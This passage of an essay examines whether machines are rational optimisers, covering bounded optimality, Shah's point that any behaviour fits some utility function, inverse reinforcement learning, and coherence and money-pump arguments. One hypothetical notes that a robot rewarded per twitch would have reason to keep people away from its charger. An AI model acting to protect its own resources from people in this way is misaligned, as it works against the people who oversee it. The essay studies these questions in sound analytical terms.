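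The basin in Flint's example excludes some starting points, although he writes that the initial estimate can be any number. The objective is as low at the negative square root of 2 as at the positive one, and the program will go to the negative root if it starts from −1. If it starts from 0, where the slope is zero, it will stop at once and return 0.

A thermostat in a heated house seems to satisfy Flint's definition. On a winter day, the room returns to about 20 degrees from 12 or from 25, even after someone has held the door open. The thermostat does this without comparing any options. Demski distinguishes selection from control. In selection, a process can try many candidates, get feedback on each, and keep only the last. In control, a system gets one path through the world, and every action on it counts. Demski's examples of control include thermostats and heat-seeking missiles. A chess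 program is a controller during a game, because it cannot take a move back, but it chooses its moves by selection. Demski considers search the best way known to build very powerful controllers.

An optimiser in the sense used here performs selection. Flint's wider notion is still useful for predicting how a system will respond to disturbance, but it includes very simple cases, such as a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. *Defining optimization*, a later discussion, notes that most people are interested in optimisation because it is in some way unusual or impressive, which a rolling ball is not. Flint treats the difference as one of degree. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over a barrier, so a system that includes the robot can cope with more kinds of disturbance.

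### What rational choice adds

A controller makes its selections within a model of the world, and Demski observes that the search can do only as well as that model. For example, a route planner may use last year's map, which shows a 12-minute route to the customer over a bridge and a 21-minute route by the road around. The search makes no error in returning the bridge route, because the map has no shorter one. If the bridge has since closed, the van will have to turn back and the trip will take 32 minutes.

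A rational agent with the same map could also take the bridge. As Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian remark in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), perfect rationality does not require omniscience, since an agent calculates expected utility from its own beliefs. The agent differs in how it uses evidence. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the bridge is closed, because the map is old, and that its utility falls by one unit a minute. The bridge route then takes 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 32 = 14 minutes on average, which is better than 21 minutes by the other route.

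Now a report arrives that another van has turned back just before the bridge. Suppose vans do this 90% of the time when the bridge is closed and 5% of the time when it is open. The chance that the bridge is closed and a van turns back is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the chance that it is open and a van turns back is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. Given the report, the probability of closure is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.045), or two thirds. The bridge route now averages just over 25 minutes, so the agent should prefer the road around. The planner has no probability to revise, so it will still return the bridge route even if it receives the same report.

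The agent can also consider actions that are not routes, such as a two-minute phone call to find out whether the bridge is open. After the report, when the probability of closure is two thirds, calling first takes an average of 2 + (1/3 × 12 + 2/3 × 21) = 20 minutes, compared with 21 for the road around. Before the report, calling first would have averaged 14.9 minutes, compared with 14 for taking the bridge without calling, so the call would have wasted time. The planner cannot make either comparison, because phone calls are not among its candidates.

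Rational choice is therefore a special case of optimising in which the objective is expected utility, the probabilities respond to evidence, and the candidates include every available action. A machine can optimise very well without meeting any of these conditions.

### Why perfect choice is out of reach

In almost any interesting situation, a real machine cannot perfectly meet all the requirements of rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the perfectly rational agent of economics as having complete information about its options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the means to solve the resulting optimisation problem. Decision theory lets us replace perfect foresight with probabilities, but the agent must still solve the optimisation problem.

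Chess shows how large the calculation can be, even when the rules are known and nothing is left to chance. Shannon estimated about 30 legal moves in a typical position and a game of about 40 moves a side, which gives roughly 10¹²⁰ variations from the start. At a million variations a second, a machine would need about 10¹⁰⁶ years to choose its first move. (Shannon wrote "over 10⁹⁰ years", which is true but much too low.) A machine could instead look up the right move in a table of every position, but Shannon estimated that there are about 10⁴³ positions, too many for anyone to build the table.

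A faster computer would not remove the problem altogether. Russell and Subramanian define a perfectly rational agent as one that maximises expected utility at every instant. But computing the best action takes time, and the agent is usually doing nothing in the meantime. An essay on the website Edge gives the example of pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car, where a decision that takes more than a few seconds is of little use.

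There are exceptions in very simple environments. In Nim, players take matches from piles, and a short calculation on the pile sizes in binary shows whether a position is won or lost. Shannon mentions that someone had already built a machine that played it perfectly. The machine needed no deep search because Nim has a mathematical rule that is always right.

### Good enough, and soon enough

Satisficing means accepting the first option that is good enough, as Simon's limited agents do, where "good enough" is defined by a preset "aspiration level". Suppose a route planner has a level of 20 minutes and the available routes, in the order it would find them, take 26, 19 and 14 minutes. It will take the 19-minute route and stop searching before it finds the 14-minute one. Whether this is sensible depends on the level, since at 30 minutes the planner would have accepted the 26-minute route. Russell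 and Subramanian credit Simon's work with describing how real agents behave, but object that it did not lead to a general account of how a limited agent should be designed.

Russell and Subramanian distinguish four standards. Three of them, perfect rationality, calculative rationality and bounded optimality, are also in Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's survey. Russell and Subramanian see little practical value in the calculative standard, because a chess program that meets it will find the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Under their fourth standard, metalevel rationality, an agent finds the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision, taking into account the time and computation that thinking takes. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that does as well as any program can on its hardware, in the environment it will face.

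Suppose that a machine has found a plan with an expected gain of 10. If it keeps searching, it will find one with an expected gain of 12, but the delay will reduce that gain by 3. Continuing would yield 12 − 3 = 9, so the machine should stop and act on the first plan. This is the right choice by the metalevel standard, but by the calculative standard the better plan is the right answer however late it comes. If the delay reduced the gain by only 1, continuing would yield 11 and would be right by the metalevel standard.

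However, the machine has to discover these numbers. If estimating them reduces the final value by 0.5, a machine that makes the estimate and then stops ends up with 9.5, instead of the 10 it would have had by stopping immediately. It could first work out whether the estimate is worth making, but that would reduce the value too. Russell and Subramanian conclude that full metalevel rationality is seldom useful, because deciding how to think is often harder than making the original decision.

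Bounded optimality avoids this regress by judging whole programs over all the situations they will meet. Suppose the machine faces two kinds of problem. Further thought raises the gain from 10 to 12 in easy problems, as above, and from 10 to 20 in hard ones. The delay subtracts 3 from the gain in both. The table compares the average results of three programs.

| Share of easy problems | Always stop | Always think on | Estimate first (cost 0.5) |
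|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 | 15 | 14.75 |
| 80% | 10 | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| 95% | 10 | 9.4 | 9.85 |

If these are the only programs the machine can run, each is bounded-optimal in one of the three environments. When 25% of the problems are easy, the best program wastes time on every easy one. When 95% are easy, the best program is a fixed rule that does no further computation on any problem.

The standard is attractive because some program must meet it. In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), Russell explains that a machine with finite speed and memory can run only finitely many programs, so one of them, or a small group of equally good ones, must do better than the rest. The computer scientist Sanmay Das favours bounded optimality as the goal of design but raises two problems with it. It is not obvious how to decide which problems an agent should expect, and even once that is decided, designing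 a provably bounded-optimal agent will typically be intractable. The table illustrates the first problem, since the best program depends on a percentage that the designer may have to guess. Russell and Subramanian did construct provably optimal agents, but for a simple class of machines, which they illustrated with an automated mail sorter.

### Do machines do well?

The second reading is that machines have always done well by some given measure of performance. Samuel's checkers player could learn to beat the person who wrote it in 8 to 10 hours of playing time. But *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) reported that a much improved version still could not outplay the masters. The claim is therefore false if a demanding measure is fixed in advance, and empty if we may choose the measure after seeing the results. Even a program that loses every game does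 well by the rules of give-away checkers, where the aim is to lose.

Bounded optimality is a fairer test than perfect play because it compares a program with the best one its hardware could run. But it doesn't support the claim that machines always do well. Even a program that wins every game may be far worse than that best program, and for most machines in use, nobody has shown how close they come to it.

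The contrast with people is weaker still. Lieder (2020) applies a similar standard, resource rationality, to human thinking, and compares people's mental shortcuts with the best strategies a brain of limited capacity could carry out. The essay on Edge likewise suggests that when people depart from the classical theory, the theory may be the wrong standard. A driver who settles on a decent route after ten seconds may come closer to bounded optimality than a planner that takes an hour to find the shortest one.

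## Whether any behaviour at all can be called rational

The third reading is that machines' choices are consistent enough to count as maximising expected utility. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has pointed out that behaviour alone can never fail this test, because for any policy one can write down a utility function that the policy maximises. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do forbid circular rankings and several other kinds of disorder, but they apply to an agent's ranking of lotteries, and an onlooker sees only what the machine does.

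### Shah's construction

A history is a complete record of what a machine observes and does, in order. If o₁ is the first observation, a₁ the first action and so on, a history of n steps is h = o₁a₁o₂a₂…oₙaₙ. At each step, a policy π prescribes an action in response to everything recorded so far. Now define a utility function over histories:

- U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π prescribes.
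- U(h) = 0 otherwise.

A machine that follows π produces a history with utility 1 whatever the world does, so its expected utility is 1. No policy can do better, because no history has a utility above 1. A machine with a 30% chance of departing from π at some point has an expected utility of only 0.7. So π maximises expected utility, and the ranking satisfies all four axioms, as any ranking by expected utility does. Katja Grace puts the point briefly in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021): an agent could always have a utility function that rates its actual history above every other. (She adds that agents which already have preferences may still face some pressure to become more goal-directed.)

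Shah's example is a robot that only twitches, whether somebody gives it a parcel, its battery is low or the building is on fire. Because its policy prescribes a twitch after every history, U is 1 for histories in which it only twitches and 0 for all others, so the robot maximises expected utility.

This robot is different from one that gains one unit of utility per twitch. Suppose the battery lasts for 100 steps, a charger is within reach, and plugging in takes one step and fills the battery. The second robot should recharge before the battery runs out, since recharging once would give it 99 + 100 = 199 twitches instead of 100. It would also have a reason to keep people away from the charger. Under Shah's function, recharging makes the utility of the whole history 0, because plugging in is not a twitch.

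Behaviour is goal-directed when we can predict it better from a goal than from a list of fixed responses. The twitching robot's list has one entry, from which we can predict everything the robot will ever do, so no goal could improve the prediction. Shah concludes that a machine can maximise expected utility without being goal-directed.

The utility function is also useless for prediction. Once we knew that only the 20-minute deadline counted for the delivery robot, we could work out that it should take the long route. With Shah's function we would need to know the route first, because the function is just the policy in another form. The same construction fits Knight Capital's faulty server equally well, by giving utility 1 to histories in which the server keeps sending orders after the customer has all the shares.

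### The same behaviour as the worst possible

If the sign of U is reversed, histories in which the robot only twitches have a utility of −1, and all others have a utility of 0. The expected utility of twitching is then −1, the lowest possible, and any other policy would do better. So the same behaviour is perfectly rational under one utility function and as irrational as possible under the other.

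A third function gives every history the same utility, so all of the robot's possible actions are equally good. This possibility causes practical trouble in inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward, a number it receives at each step. The inverse problem is to work out from an agent's behaviour which reward function it is maximising. Engineers might do this with recordings of human drivers so that they don't have to specify how much worse it is to hit a pedestrian than to run a stop sign.

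Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and found that a large set of reward functions fits any observed policy. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits them with first noticing that this set includes a reward of zero everywhere. If every action earns nothing, every policy is optimal, including the observed one.

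Ng and Russell dealt with this by adding their own preferences. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they favoured small rewards and reward functions that separate the expert's action as far as possible from the next best one. A later method, in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024), looks for a reward function under which the expert does much better than a poor policy, such as one that acts at random.

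These methods are sensible when the agent is an expert with a goal, but they assume this and so cannot establish it. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh note in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward. They also point out that an agent that is indifferent to everything may do anything, including behave exactly like an agent with a goal.

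### Goals and skill

A chess player who loses every game may be trying to win and playing badly, or may be losing on purpose, and the losses alone don't show which. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general this problem is. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward function R, which describes what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's biases, mistakes and false beliefs. An onlooker sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

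Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. This is because there is always a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward function is. Behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function unless we assume something about the planner.

The delivery robot keeps using the short route after roadworks have made it the slower one. The natural explanation is that the robot is supposed to be quick and has no information about the roadworks. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three much simpler kinds of explanation, which fit any policy. The table applies them to the robot.

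| Explanation | What the robot wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | Reward 1 for the short route, 0 for the long | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Fully anti-rational | Reward −1 for the short route, 0 for the long | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | Reward 0 for everything | Takes the short route whatever the rewards are |

A programmer could build the anti-rational explanation into Samuel's checkers program by reversing the sign of the piece count, as for give-away checkers, and swapping "maximise" and "minimise" throughout the search. The two changes would cancel out, and the program would make the same moves as before.

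Watching the agent for longer does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that have not come up. This makes the problem worse than two familiar ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. The first is the choice of zero and unit for the rewards, which is as harmless as it is for utilities. The second arises when two different reward functions recommend the same policy in one environment, but an observer can tell them apart by watching a fully rational agent in other environments.

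The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants a machine to help people by inferring their goals. Suppose a machine controls the heating and cannot tell whether the owner wants it on or off. The right setting is worth 1 to the owner and the wrong one −1. If the machine guesses wrong, it falls short of the best result by 2, the largest possible shortfall. If it tosses a coin, it falls short by 1 on average, whichever setting the owner wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that for any policy, there is some reward function under which the shortfall is at least half the largest possible one, so no policy can do better than the coin toss in general.

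### Why simplicity is not enough

Scientists often use Occam's razor to choose between hypotheses that fit the same data, preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Because a planner and a reward function that fit the behaviour can generate it, no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a program that outputs the policy needs only a few extra instructions to output any of the three explanations in the table. All three are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be, and Occam's razor gives no reason to reject them.

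Another explanation of the same behaviour is nearly the same length as the natural one. It reverses the sign of the reward function and has the planner do the opposite of what it would normally do. Under this explanation, the robot's goal is to deliver slowly, but it is very bad at doing so. We can't choose between the two explanations by preferring the simpler one, even though they attribute opposite goals to the robot.

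Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanations people find reasonable are much more complicated than the trivial ones. A reasonable account of a person's choices would have to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. A reasonable explanation therefore includes many judgements that do not follow from the behaviour.

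This part of the argument is a conjecture, and it is weaker than the rest. If a brain does contain goals and a method of pursuing them, the shortest description of its behaviour may well include both, which would make the true explanation about as short as the trivial ones. Even then, the true explanation would only tie with them, and so would its twin. The result also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that somebody could design a language in which the right explanation has the shortest code, but the designer would have to know that explanation already.

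In everyday life, people attribute goals and mistakes to one another and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They conclude that we can infer people's goals, but only with such assumptions, and compare this to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

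### Limiting what utility can depend on

Shah's function works because it can depend on anything in a history, including the machine's own actions. We can give the test some content by restricting what the function may depend on. Suppose the delivery robot reverses its ranking of the two routes when the customer might cancel whichever route it takes. If its utility may depend only on the arrival time and on whether the customer cancels, the reversal violates independence, and no utility function fits. If we may also count "arriving in 18 minutes on a day when the customer might have cancelled" as a separate outcome, a utility function does fit.

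A strict limit can exclude reasonable aims. If utility could depend only on where the parcels are at the end of the day, an agent could not prefer handing over a parcel at the door to throwing it through a window. Reinforcement learning has a standard compromise, the Markov reward function, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks an engineer can convey with Markov rewards. They considered three types of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. A reward function expresses a task of the first type if it makes all the acceptable policies equally good and every other policy worse. They proved that each type includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

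A small example has the same structure as one of theirs. A cleaning robot visits the kitchen and then the hall, and in each room it can use a mop or a vacuum cleaner. Its owner wants it to use each tool once and doesn't mind which goes where. Write K for the rewards in the kitchen and H for those in the hall:

- The two acceptable policies earn K(mop) + H(vacuum) and K(vacuum) + H(mop).
- The two unacceptable policies earn K(mop) + H(mop) and K(vacuum) + H(vacuum).

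The two pairs have the same total reward, because each contains all four rewards once, so the acceptable policies cannot both be better than the unacceptable ones. If the owner chooses rewards that make both acceptable policies optimal, the unacceptable ones will be optimal too.

Another example from Abel and colleagues is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, where any of the four directions will do. A less interesting case, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also discusses, involves two policies that differ only in a state neither reaches, so no reward could separate them. Inexpressible tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. Some of the sets were inexpressible in nearly every setting they tried. The share that Markov rewards could express fell as the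 acceptable policies became less alike.

However, the theorem is about tasks, and it excludes much less behaviour than it might seem to. Any single policy that responds only to the current state is optimal under a Markov reward that gives 1 for the action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other. This is the fully rational explanation in the table above. A robot that only twitches therefore passes the test, as does one that always mops the kitchen and vacuums the hall.

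The limit matters when behaviour depends on the past. Suppose the cleaning robot uses either tool in the kitchen, depending on the day, and always switches to the other in the hall. A constant Markov reward makes this behaviour optimal, but no Markov reward makes it better than using the same tool twice. The limit is easy to avoid by including the tool the robot has just used in the state of the hall. A reward of 1 for switching tools is then Markov and makes switching better than repeating. The engineer could also score the two tools separately and require at least one point for each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) extends this idea by proving that, for any set of policies that do not choose at random, some list of Markov rewards characterises that set.

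So even with a restriction, behaviour can fail the test only if somebody decides what counts as a state or an outcome before observing the behaviour. Researchers do this when they give a language model a fixed list of options and check whether its choices are consistent. Without such a list, they could explain away any apparent inconsistency by describing the outcomes more finely.

### Knowing what the agent is after

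We can also give the test content by using what we know about the agent's aims. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms.

*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) discusses an example from Amartya Sen in which a dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or nothing, and politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, the guest would have taken one. This violates a standard condition on revealed preference, meaning a preference inferred from what someone chooses when other options are available. Taking an apple when there are two suggests that the guest prefers an apple to nothing, but the guest makes the opposite choice when there is only one. Anyone who knows about table manners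 would still find the choices consistent, because taking the last apple is impolite.

In the other example, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The guest does not want the cocaine, but learns something about the house from the offer that makes tea there less attractive.

Machines can produce the same pattern. Suppose a robot in a shop takes an item for a customer when two are on the shelf but refuses to take the last one. It may be following a sensible rule to keep one item on display, or it may have a counting error that makes it treat a shelf with one item as empty. The choices are the same in both cases, so the shop's owner has to know the rule to tell whether the robot is working properly.

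Bossert and Suzumura answer Sen by adding norms to the theory. They list the options that a norm forbids in each situation, and require the agent's choice to be at least as good as every remaining option. The norm forbids the guest to take the last apple, so leaving it is not evidence of whether the guest likes apples. It therefore no longer conflicts with taking one of two apples, which is evidence that the guest likes them.

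This works only if we know the norm independently of the agent's choices. Bossert and Suzumura put almost no limit on what a norm may forbid, although they do not claim that every norm is a good one. An observer could therefore wait for the agent to choose and then suppose that a norm forbade every other option. Any choice would then be the best permitted option, because it would be the only one. This is Shah's construction with prohibitions in place of utilities.

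Sen's examples show that an apparent contradiction does not prove irrationality. In *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, Sen (2012) answers yes to the question in his title. His claim that the whole idea of internal consistency is confused goes further than the examples require. We need knowledge from outside the choices themselves to decide whether "the last apple" and "one of two apples" are the same option, but once we have decided, anyone can check mechanically whether the choices are consistent.

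We can sometimes learn a machine's objective by reading its program. Samuel's checkers player contains a piece count and an instruction to maximise it, so we don't need to infer its objective from its moves. But we still have to interpret the code. If a programmer reversed the sign of the count and had the program minimise it, the program would choose the same moves, and hardly anyone would say that it was now trying to lose and failing. A trained neural network usually contains no such instruction, so researchers may have to ask whether attributing a goal to it helps predict what it will do in new situations.

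### Is every machine an expected-utility maximiser?

If utility may depend on anything, the third reading is true of every machine. It is also true of a rock, which stays where it is until something moves it and so perfectly maximises the function that gives utility 1 to histories in which it does that. It is true of people too, since someone who keeps buying lottery tickets to get rich maximises the function that gives utility 1 to exactly those purchases. The reading therefore cannot support the popular contrast between rational machines and irrational people.

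If we limit what utility may depend on, the third reading becomes a claim that can be false. Suppose utility depends only on how much money Knight Capital has, and more is better. By this standard, the faulty router did very badly, since doing nothing would have saved the company a fortune.

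## Whether the risk of exploitation makes machines coherent

An observer can always invent a utility function that fits a machine's past behaviour. But if the machine has preferences of its own and they conflict, it may lose money by acting on them. Some AI researchers argue that advanced machines will avoid such losses, and that they can do so only by behaving as expected-utility maximisers. If they are right, we could expect machines to become coherent, meaning consistent with the axioms of decision theory, regardless of how an observer describes their behaviour.

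### A pump with three trades

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with a sure loss. Suppose a delivery firm's purchasing program prefers van B to van A, C to B, and A to C, and will pay $1 to swap a van for one it prefers. It starts with van A and $100.

| Trade | Van afterwards | Money afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | $100 |
| Pays $1 to swap A for B | B | $99 |
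| Pays $1 to swap B for C | C | $98 |
| Pays $1 to swap C for A | A | $97 |

After the three trades, the program has the van it started with and $3 less. A dealer who keeps offering the same trades can take $99 in 33 rounds. The program's circular ranking violates the transitivity axiom.

Paying to end up back where one started is not always a loss. Katja Grace (2021) gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home. The traveller ends up back home with less money, but wanted the trip. The purchasing program has lost something only if its preferences concern only which van it ends up with and how much money it has left.

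### From money pumps to expected utility

In 2007 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility theory from the need to avoid vulnerabilities of this kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later made similar claims. One of his examples is an agent that pays someone a cent to throw a switch and another cent to throw it back. He holds that an agent whose choices fit no utility function must in some way be working against its own goals.

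Arguments of this type are called coherence arguments. They rely on the idea of a dominated strategy, which is one that is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. The usual version has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Unless an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility, it is liable to follow a dominated strategy.
2. Sufficiently advanced machines will not follow dominated strategies.
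3. So sufficiently advanced machines can be represented as maximising expected utility.

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes three ways that losses could lead to coherent machines. The purchasing program might detect that it has lost $3 and revise its ranking. The firm might rewrite or replace the program. Or a rival with a more consistent program might take the firm's business.

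### What the theorems say

Elliott Thornley, then a philosophy fellow at the Center for AI Safety, rejected the first premise in 2023. In *There are no coherence theorems*, which he wrote as EJT, he went through the theorems people cite for the premise and found that none of them supports it.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links expected utility to the four axioms, but it does not imply that an agent violating them will lose anything. The same is true of Savage's theorem.

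Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they concern probabilities. Suppose a machine assigns a 60% probability to rain tomorrow and a 60% probability to no rain. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not, and so spend $1.20 to receive $1. Avoiding such losses is a good reason for its probabilities to add up to 1, but a machine with faultless probabilities can still have preferences that violate any of the four axioms.

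The complete class theorem comes closer to showing that an agent must be coherent to avoid losses. It states that a policy avoids being dominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to all possible circumstances. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it cannot show that an agent needs such preferences to avoid losses.

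Shah replied to Thornley with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every swap, which is negative if the agent would have to be paid to accept. If no circle of swaps has a total price above zero, then an agent that would pay to swap A for B, and B for C, must demand payment to swap C for A. Otherwise the three prices would add up to more than zero. This derives a consistency condition from the absence of money pumps, but it rules out only circular preferences. Shah also acknowledged that giving the agent a price for every swap assumes completeness.

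### An egg and a wedding album

Thornley thinks completeness is the weak point. An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. It may be indifferent, as most people are between two pots of ten dollar bills. They would prefer either pot if it had an extra dollar. Or it may be unable to rank the options, which he calls a preferential gap. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar.

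No utility function can represent a gap like this. Let A be the egg, A− the egg minus a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and either of them. If having no preference meant equal utility, A and A− would both have the same utility as B, and so as each other, which contradicts the agent's preference for A over A−.

Such an agent can lose a dollar in two trades. It starts with the egg (A) and may swap it for the album, because it does not prefer the egg. It may then pay a dollar to swap the album for the egg, because it does not prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar (A−). It ends up with A−, although it could have kept A.

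But unlike the program with the circular ranking, the agent can refuse either trade without acting against a preference. Thornley proposes a rule that prevents the loss by forbidding the agent to choose any option worse than one it has already turned down. Once the agent has traded the egg (A) for the album (B), it cannot take A−, so it keeps the album. It does not regard the album as worse than the egg, so by its own standards it has lost nothing.

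Thornley also argues that the rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A to reach a choice between X and Y, and the rule now forbids X because X is worse than A. The rule would force a bad choice only if Y were worse than X. But then Y would also be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept A. If an agent cannot look ahead, its losses may be due to ignorance rather than a fault in its preferences.

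One commenter asked whether following the rule amounts to having complete preferences, since an agent that has chosen B over A now acts as if it preferred B to A−. Thornley answered that it does so only once the agent has turned down a wide enough range of options, which could take a very long time or never happen.

### Replies to Thornley

Several commenters objected to the title of Thornley's post, saying that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about coherence in an ordinary sense. One compared the post to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions don't always hold. Thornley replied that readers may use the name as they like, but that the first premise is still false. The complaint about the title is fair, but the argument is still unsound.

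The same commenter objected that hardly anyone believes advanced machines will be perfectly coherent, and that a powerful machine might satisfy the axioms everywhere except in one situation that never comes up. But Thornley was denying the weaker claim that every agent that is not an expected-utility maximiser would follow a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. The commenter's machine escapes exploitation because nobody finds its weakness, whereas an agent that follows Thornley's rule has no such weakness as long as the three conditions hold.

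Shah agreed about completeness but thought Thornley had overstated its importance. He thought the assumption that the machine has preferences at all was more important.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends completeness more directly in his 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*, which defends all four axioms. His argument relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach. When the agent is choosing between B and A−, it can no longer get A, so A is irrelevant and taking A− is not irrational. Yet the two trades together are irrational, because they waste a dollar. Gustafsson holds that an irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice, so the mistake must have been giving up A. He concludes that an agent should keep A whenever the alternative is a later choice between A− and B,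 and he uses this requirement to build a second money pump in which incomplete preferences force the agent to lose.

In a discussion with Thornley, Gustafsson objected that an agent choosing between B and A− has no reason at that moment to rule out A−. He added that the wish to avoid money pumps cannot justify Thornley's rule, because an agent could also avoid them by having complete preferences.

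Coherence arguments are meant to predict what machines will do, so they work only if advanced machines satisfy separability. There is little reason to think they will, even though Gustafsson may well be right about what rationality requires. A programmer can give a machine a list of the options it has rejected and tell it to check the list before each choice. The machine will then avoid the loss, whether or not its reasons are rational. Thornley also points out that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume complete preferences, so they would not work against a machine whose preferences are incomplete.

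### Sharing a pizza

The researcher John Wentworth has defended both sides of this question. His *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes a committee that changes what it has only when every member agrees. Each member maximises a utility function, but the committee has no preference between options that its members rank differently. Wentworth showed that we can represent any agent whose preferences do not run in circles as such a committee. His main example is a financial market, which is very hard to exploit but in general has no utility function.

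A committee like this never ends up with something it considers worse than what it had, but it can miss a sure gain. Suppose it has the egg and will be offered two swaps, first the egg for the album, then the album for the egg plus a dollar. It will refuse the first swap because it does not prefer the album to the egg, so it will never receive the dollar.

Wentworth later changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), argue that agents with gaps like these have a reason to fill them. Their example is the two of them sharing a pizza, which they will exchange only if both prefer the new topping. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

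| Topping | Wentworth | Lorell |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Wentworth and Lorell both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But Wentworth vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose each agrees to give up his veto. The first swap leaves Wentworth worse off by 1 and Lorell better off by 2, while the second leaves Wentworth better off by 2 and Lorell worse off by 1. If the two swaps happen equally often, both are better off overall, and together they now rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

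If one swap is more common than the other, Lorell and Wentworth can balance their gains by drawing lots. Suppose they expect 10 offers of the first swap and 40 of the second. If both gave up their vetoes, Lorell would gain 20 and lose 40, so he would not agree. They could instead draw lots when they sign, so that Wentworth gives up his veto for certain and Lorell gives up his with a probability of one quarter. Each can then expect to gain 20 and lose 10.

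This is the best reply to Thornley because it explains why an agent might want to complete its preferences even if nobody is exploiting it. Wentworth and Lorell don't claim a rigorous proof, and they list several weak points. The two people must expect the same offers, or they may not find odds that suit them both. The two people must also plan ahead when they sign the contract, but in the simple version of the model they ignore the future whenever they trade.

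Thornley objected that the argument considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, refusing any offer that is not an improvement. An agent that knows both offers are coming can accept the album in order to trade it for the egg plus a dollar, without deciding how the egg compares with the album.

Real markets raise a difficulty for Wentworth and Lorell too, who note that most economists deny that a typical market acts like a single utility maximiser. If their theorem applied, somebody could make money by arranging the missing contracts. Perhaps nobody has thought of it, or designing such contracts and persuading people to sign them may cost more than it would earn.

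### Would advanced machines avoid exploitation?

The philosopher Adam Bales takes a somewhat different view of money pumps from Thornley, but he also argues that a machine could avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility. The second premise of the coherence argument, that advanced machines will avoid dominated strategies, is also less certain than it looks.

A money pump needs somebody to offer the right trades in the right order. If the purchasing program meets such a dealer ten times a year and loses $3 each time, its circular ranking costs the firm $30 a year. A $1,000 repair would take more than 33 years to pay for itself. The firm could also add one line of code that forbids the program to buy back a van it has just sold. This would stop the dealer but leave the ranking circular. One commenter on Grace's post expected cheap fixes of this kind to weaken the pressure for coherence.

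To be coherent, a machine needs complete preferences, which means it must be able to compare every pair of options it could face. Working out these comparisons may take more computation than it saves. Grace reconstructs a version of the argument that allows for this, as it predicts only that machines will become more coherent until further improvement is not worth the resources it takes. This is more believable than the prediction that machines will maximise expected utility, but much weaker.

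### Is there a force towards goals?

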